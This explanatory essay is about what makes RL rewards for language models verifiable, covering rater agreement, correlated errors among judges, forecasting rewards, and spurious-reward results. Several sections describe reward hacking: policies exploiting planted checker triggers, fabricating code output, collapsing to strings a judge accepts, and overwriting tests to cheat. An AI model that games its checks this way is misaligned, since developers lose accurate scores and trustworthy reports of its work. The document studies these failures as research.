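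If agreement rises when raters get clearer definitions, more time or more expertise, at least part of their disagreement was not a matter of taste. The Rubicon Boundaries raised the overlap between annotators' time spans, and physicians disagreed about half as often when a conversation left out no important information. But a definition can also produce agreement by changing the question, as when moderators look for listed words instead of deciding what is offensive. Expertise can also bring a shared taste, so the trained writers' higher agreement doesn't mean the general readers' preferences are mistaken.

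Asking the same person twice would help with this problem. A rater who reverses a verdict a month later, with no new information, was probably careless or undecided, while one who repeats it against the majority has a stable view. Chung and colleagues found evidence that readers have stable literary tastes, because a model could predict a reader's choices from their earlier ones.

Researchers can also ask whether a rating is acceptable instead of whether it matches someone else's. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for writing legal briefs, had people grade ratings from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fully fair). For summaries of legal arguments, the model judge's ratings received an average grade of 4.6, while the averages for individual human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. A judge can therefore differ from each expert and still give ratings that experts accept. However, the study was small, and ratings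 near the middle of a scale may seem fair more easily than extreme ones.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The formula for objective questions assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If they share a misconception, agreement overstates their accuracy, and a judge that answers correctly is penalized. Suppose that people agree 81% of the time, but that on 10% of the questions they all give the same wrong answer. They must then agree on 79% of the remaining questions, so each rater is right on 88% of those and 79% of all questions. The formula would estimate their accuracy at 89% from the 81% agreement.

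A judge that is always right matches a rater 79% of the time, which is less often than two people match each other. A judge that shares the misconception but is otherwise always right matches a rater 89% of the time. A developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

Bavaresco and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest that the human raters may need checking too. They found that every model's graded ratings agreed more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. One explanation they offer is that both models and non-experts rely on superficial features of a text. If so, testing a judge against untrained raters would make it look better than it is.

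Using several model judges helps less than one might hope. The nine judges mentioned earlier, whose votes were worth about two independent ones, come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For k = 9, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, since the number cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about half of the 51, the judges chose "contradiction", the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. A few of the 51 may be errors in the answer key rather than by the judges.

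A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and cleverer ways of counting the votes don't solve the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the methods tested on these nine judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Another study had more success with a method that allows for shared biases, which beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither approach has been tested in reinforcement learning. A better way to find shared errors is to add a different kind of check, such as running a program or having an expert solve the problem without seeing the other answers.

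## Where the line between verifiable and non-verifiable rewards falls

Developers draw the line between verifiable and non-verifiable rewards in at least three ways. Some ask whether a rule can score the answer. Others set several conditions, such as fast checking and agreement about what is right. Still others ask whether the policy can find and exploit the checker's errors. Arithmetic problems are verifiable under all three approaches and short stories are not, but many cases in between are verifiable under some approaches and not others.

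### Rules wherever possible

Before R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used rules or test cases wherever they could check an answer, because such checks are hard to manipulate. If the right answer was in free form, a reward model checked whether the response matched it. For requests such as creative writing, which had no right answer to compare against, the reward model scored the response using only the question and the response itself.

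R1's developers did not use reward models to train it in mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that they had seen reward hacking, and that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. The paper names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

Whether a rule can score the answer is a simple test, and it tends to select checkers that are hard to exploit. But it does not account for how long the check takes. A program can score a software repair by running tests, yet R1's developers made little use of reinforcement learning for such work because the evaluations took too long. They give this as the reason R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. The test also does not account for whether the reference is trustworthy. A rule can compare a label with a majority vote even if the vote was 51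 to 49 and the reference is therefore doubtful.

### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task depends on five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
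- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is meant loosely, since Wei offers no scale for measuring verifiability.

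Preparation can make a task easier to check, such as writing an answer key for a competition problem or a good test suite for a program. A list of famous players would help check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but somebody would still have to look up the players who aren't on it. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people in general would take years.

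In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy asks whether a model can practice the task. The model must be able to start afresh and make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each one. Karpathy does not require people to agree on what is right. He lists creative tasks among those that lag behind, although short stories meet his conditions if taken literally, because a model can write thousands of them and a reward model can score each one. The automated reward evidently has to track quality as well, which Wei states as a separate condition.

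### Forecasts are objective but slow to check

Forecasting shows why speed must be a separate condition. Nearly everyone accepts the result of an election once it is over, but a forecast made in June about a November election can't be rewarded until November.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment designed for this delay. The model searches for information about a future event and states the probability that it will happen. The environment stores the attempt, looks up the outcome on a scheduled date, and then computes the reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents a similar method as an extension of RLVR and reports large improvements in accuracy and calibration. Developers can avoid the wait by asking about past events, but only if neither the training data nor the search results reveal what happened.

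A single outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 90%, and the penalty is the squared error:

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecast gets the better score 70% of the time, although the program records every outcome correctly. About 85 independent questions like this one would be needed before the average difference in score was twice its standard error. Forecasting therefore needs many more questions than arithmetic to give as much guidance, and each answer takes longer to arrive.

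### How error rates weaken the signal

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the checker's two error rates determine how well the score follows quality. Because the update compares each answer with the group's mean, only the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers matters. As noted earlier, random errors shrink this gap from 1 to J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi cite these rates for two checkers on a set of 500 MATH problems:

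| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The judge's signal is a little over half as strong as the rule's. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the comparison further. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by J divided by this standard deviation.

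Suppose the policy solves a question 20% of the time. A perfect checker would separate right from wrong answers by 2.5 on average. The rule rewards 18% of all answers and separates them by 2.34, while the judge rewards 44% and separates them by only 1.01. About 62% of the judge's rewards go to wrong answers, but the average update still favors right answers because each is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one.

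In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, the sign of J determines whether right or wrong answers eventually take over, and its size affects only how fast this happens. They tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Real training runs are finite, however, so errors can still lower the final score. In these experiments, the score was 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so false positives lowered the score more. The effect of errors also depends on the model. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH problems after training with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only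 30% were inverted, although J was still 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

J describes the checker's errors on the answers that the policy currently writes. It doesn't show whether the policy can learn to write more of the answers that the checker wrongly accepts. The trigger word "python", mentioned earlier, comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in a checker for sums of decimal numbers. The table compares it with other planted errors and shows the accuracy of two models after training:

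| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though in one case they lowered OLMo's score by more than 13 points. The planted words did far more damage. A model could open with "Certainly" and then solve the problem properly, so it kept much of its skill, but the reward put little pressure on it to improve. The word "python" led the model to write a short program and make up the output without running it.

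To predict such effects, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. If this average is negative, the trigger is associated with wrong answers, and rewarding it can destroy the policy's skill, provided the trigger is common enough at the start of training. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, and rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt, which reduced its accuracy to 2%. The phrase "let me verify" was about as closely associated with wrong answers but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. It died out during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

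At the start, J was about 0.85 for the checker that rewarded "reason step by", because it accepted few wrong answers and rejected no right ones. J was only 0.5 for the checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers. A developer choosing by J would have picked the first checker, which ruined the model.

Removing some false positives can make training worse. One checker accepted sums that were somewhat too high or too low. A version that accepted errors in only one direction had a lower initial false positive rate but produced a less accurate policy, probably because the policy learned to err in that direction.

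Whether an error is dangerous also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no harm.

Model judges have triggers that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, researchers retrained a judge to reject the triggers they had found. The retraining prevented the collapses, but a new search found triggers that still fooled judges retrained this way 9% to 31% of the time.

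When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, policies that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. But the researchers had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

This evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results each come from a single run. The survey therefore supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors better than it supports any particular estimate of the damage they cause.

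### The seven kinds of answer compared

The three approaches give these verdicts on the kinds of answer discussed so far:

| Answer | Can a rule score it? | Does it meet Wei's conditions? | Can the policy exploit the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option from a list | yes | exam questions do, disputed labels don't | hardly, though lucky guesses earn rewards |
| Final answer in mathematics | yes | yes, apart from ranking | rarely, since most errors are rejections |
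| Time span | yes | partly, since people disagree about boundaries | yes, by copying the annotators' habits |
| Program or proof | yes | yes, if the check is fast | yes for weak tests or faulty formal statements |
| Short fact | often not | mostly, with a good judge | depends on the judge |
| Medical advice | only some criteria | no, since physicians often disagree | yes, through the judge or the rubric |
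| Short story | no | no | yes |

Disputed labels pass the first test because a rule can check perfectly whether an answer matches the majority vote. They also give the policy no faulty comparison to exploit. Only Wei's condition of agreement excludes them, so a score can resist exploitation and still not measure what is right.

Short facts, by contrast, often fail the first test, but people agree closely on whether an answer matches the reference, and some model judges gave better training results than rules. Excluding every reward that comes from a model would discard these successes along with the failures.

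Programs seem safe by the first two standards, but their tests can be attacked. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker whose wrong patches passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also describe an experiment in which policies could overwrite the tests, and the same checker was adequate for some policies but not for others. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first imitated worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and two of those six were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

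For this reason, "verifiable" describes a checker used with a particular policy better than it describes a kind of question. But a developer can't be sure in advance what a policy will discover. Preferring rules is a sensible precaution, and Wei's conditions help identify tasks on which training is practical, but developers still need to check the policy's answers during training against a source of truth that the reward doesn't use.

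### When random rewards raise the score

All three approaches assume that a model improves because the reward favors right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, challenged this assumption by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the 500 MATH problems. These are the gains after 300 steps:

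| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, if a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin has a J of zero, so the model should not have improved systematically. Rewarding a wrong answer gives a negative J, so the model should have become worse.

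Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly gained little from coin-flip rewards or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from the substitute rewards on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model. Correct rewards did clearly better on that test.

One explanation is that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to write its reasoning as Python code, which it does without running the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't, and the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. But if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the score only to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even a rise to 100% would have added less than 12 points, so something else must have improved as well.

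*Spurious Rewards* also describes how rewarding answers by coin toss could strengthen a model's habits. The training algorithm limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common habits can therefore gain more than rare ones.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this effect is too small to give a meaningful signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean that such gains are not limited to Qwen2.5-Math.

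Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format. A model can then gain many points just by getting used to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training.

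*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the strings came with instructions for solving a mathematics problem. The prompt can bring out a useful behavior that some random updates then reinforce, even when there is no problem to solve.

These explanations may all be partly true, and how much each contributes is still disputed. They weaken the evidence from any study that tests a new reward only by a Qwen model's gains on an old benchmark. Correct rewards still matter, since OLMo improved substantially only with them. Two useful controls are a training run with random rewards and a test on questions written after the model was trained.

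### Does progress follow verifiability?

Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify, and Karpathy argues that this pattern is already visible. Mathematical results from 2026 seem to support them. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. Dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked proof in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, OpenAI's AI produced a new result by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof came with a machine-checked version in Lean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems.

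Games also provide clear scores and unlimited attempts. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Results on ordinary office work were less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

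The contrast fits Wei's prediction, but verifiability is not the only difference between a proof and a research article. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather context and use several tools, which would make them difficult even with a perfect checker. Mathematics and code also had an early advantage in data. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the base model's training text contained a substantial amount of both, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The effect of investment is harder to separate from that of verifiability. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and companies have good reason to invest most where they can measure success.

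Benchmark results are biased toward the claim. Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but tasks rarely become benchmarks unless there is a practical way to grade answers. Hong and colleagues make the same point about the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects. Progress on hard-to-grade tasks could therefore be faster than it looks.

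Progress on work that people have to grade by hand does not seem to be slow. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Epoch's November results, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 scored in October. If the tasks and the grading stayed the same, that is a large improvement in about a month.

The development of DeepSeek-R1 allows a better comparison, because the base model and the developers stayed the same. The table shows scores on a mathematics competition and on two chat benchmarks that use model judges:

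| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After it | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before the final stage | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the final stage, which added preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had little effect on the chat benchmarks, which is good evidence that a model improves most on the tasks it is rewarded for. The final stage used learned reward models and raised the chat scores by 17 and 25 points, so non-verifiable rewards can also produce large gains. Some of those gains may reflect the preferences of model judges, since the developers used ArenaHard's prompt format to create the preference data.

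A perfect checker is not enough for progress either. Lean could check a proof of any open conjecture, but a policy that never finds a valid proof never receives a reward. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' equations, if the probability of a right answer starts at zero, it stays there. What the model has already learned from its data therefore limits what it can learn from even the best reward.

Verifiability probably speeds up progress, but the evidence doesn't show that progress is strictly proportional to it. Hong's November results also point to an obstacle to training on office work. The models tended to rate their own output above better human work, so a policy trained on their judgements could be rewarded for the faults that Epoch's staff marked down.
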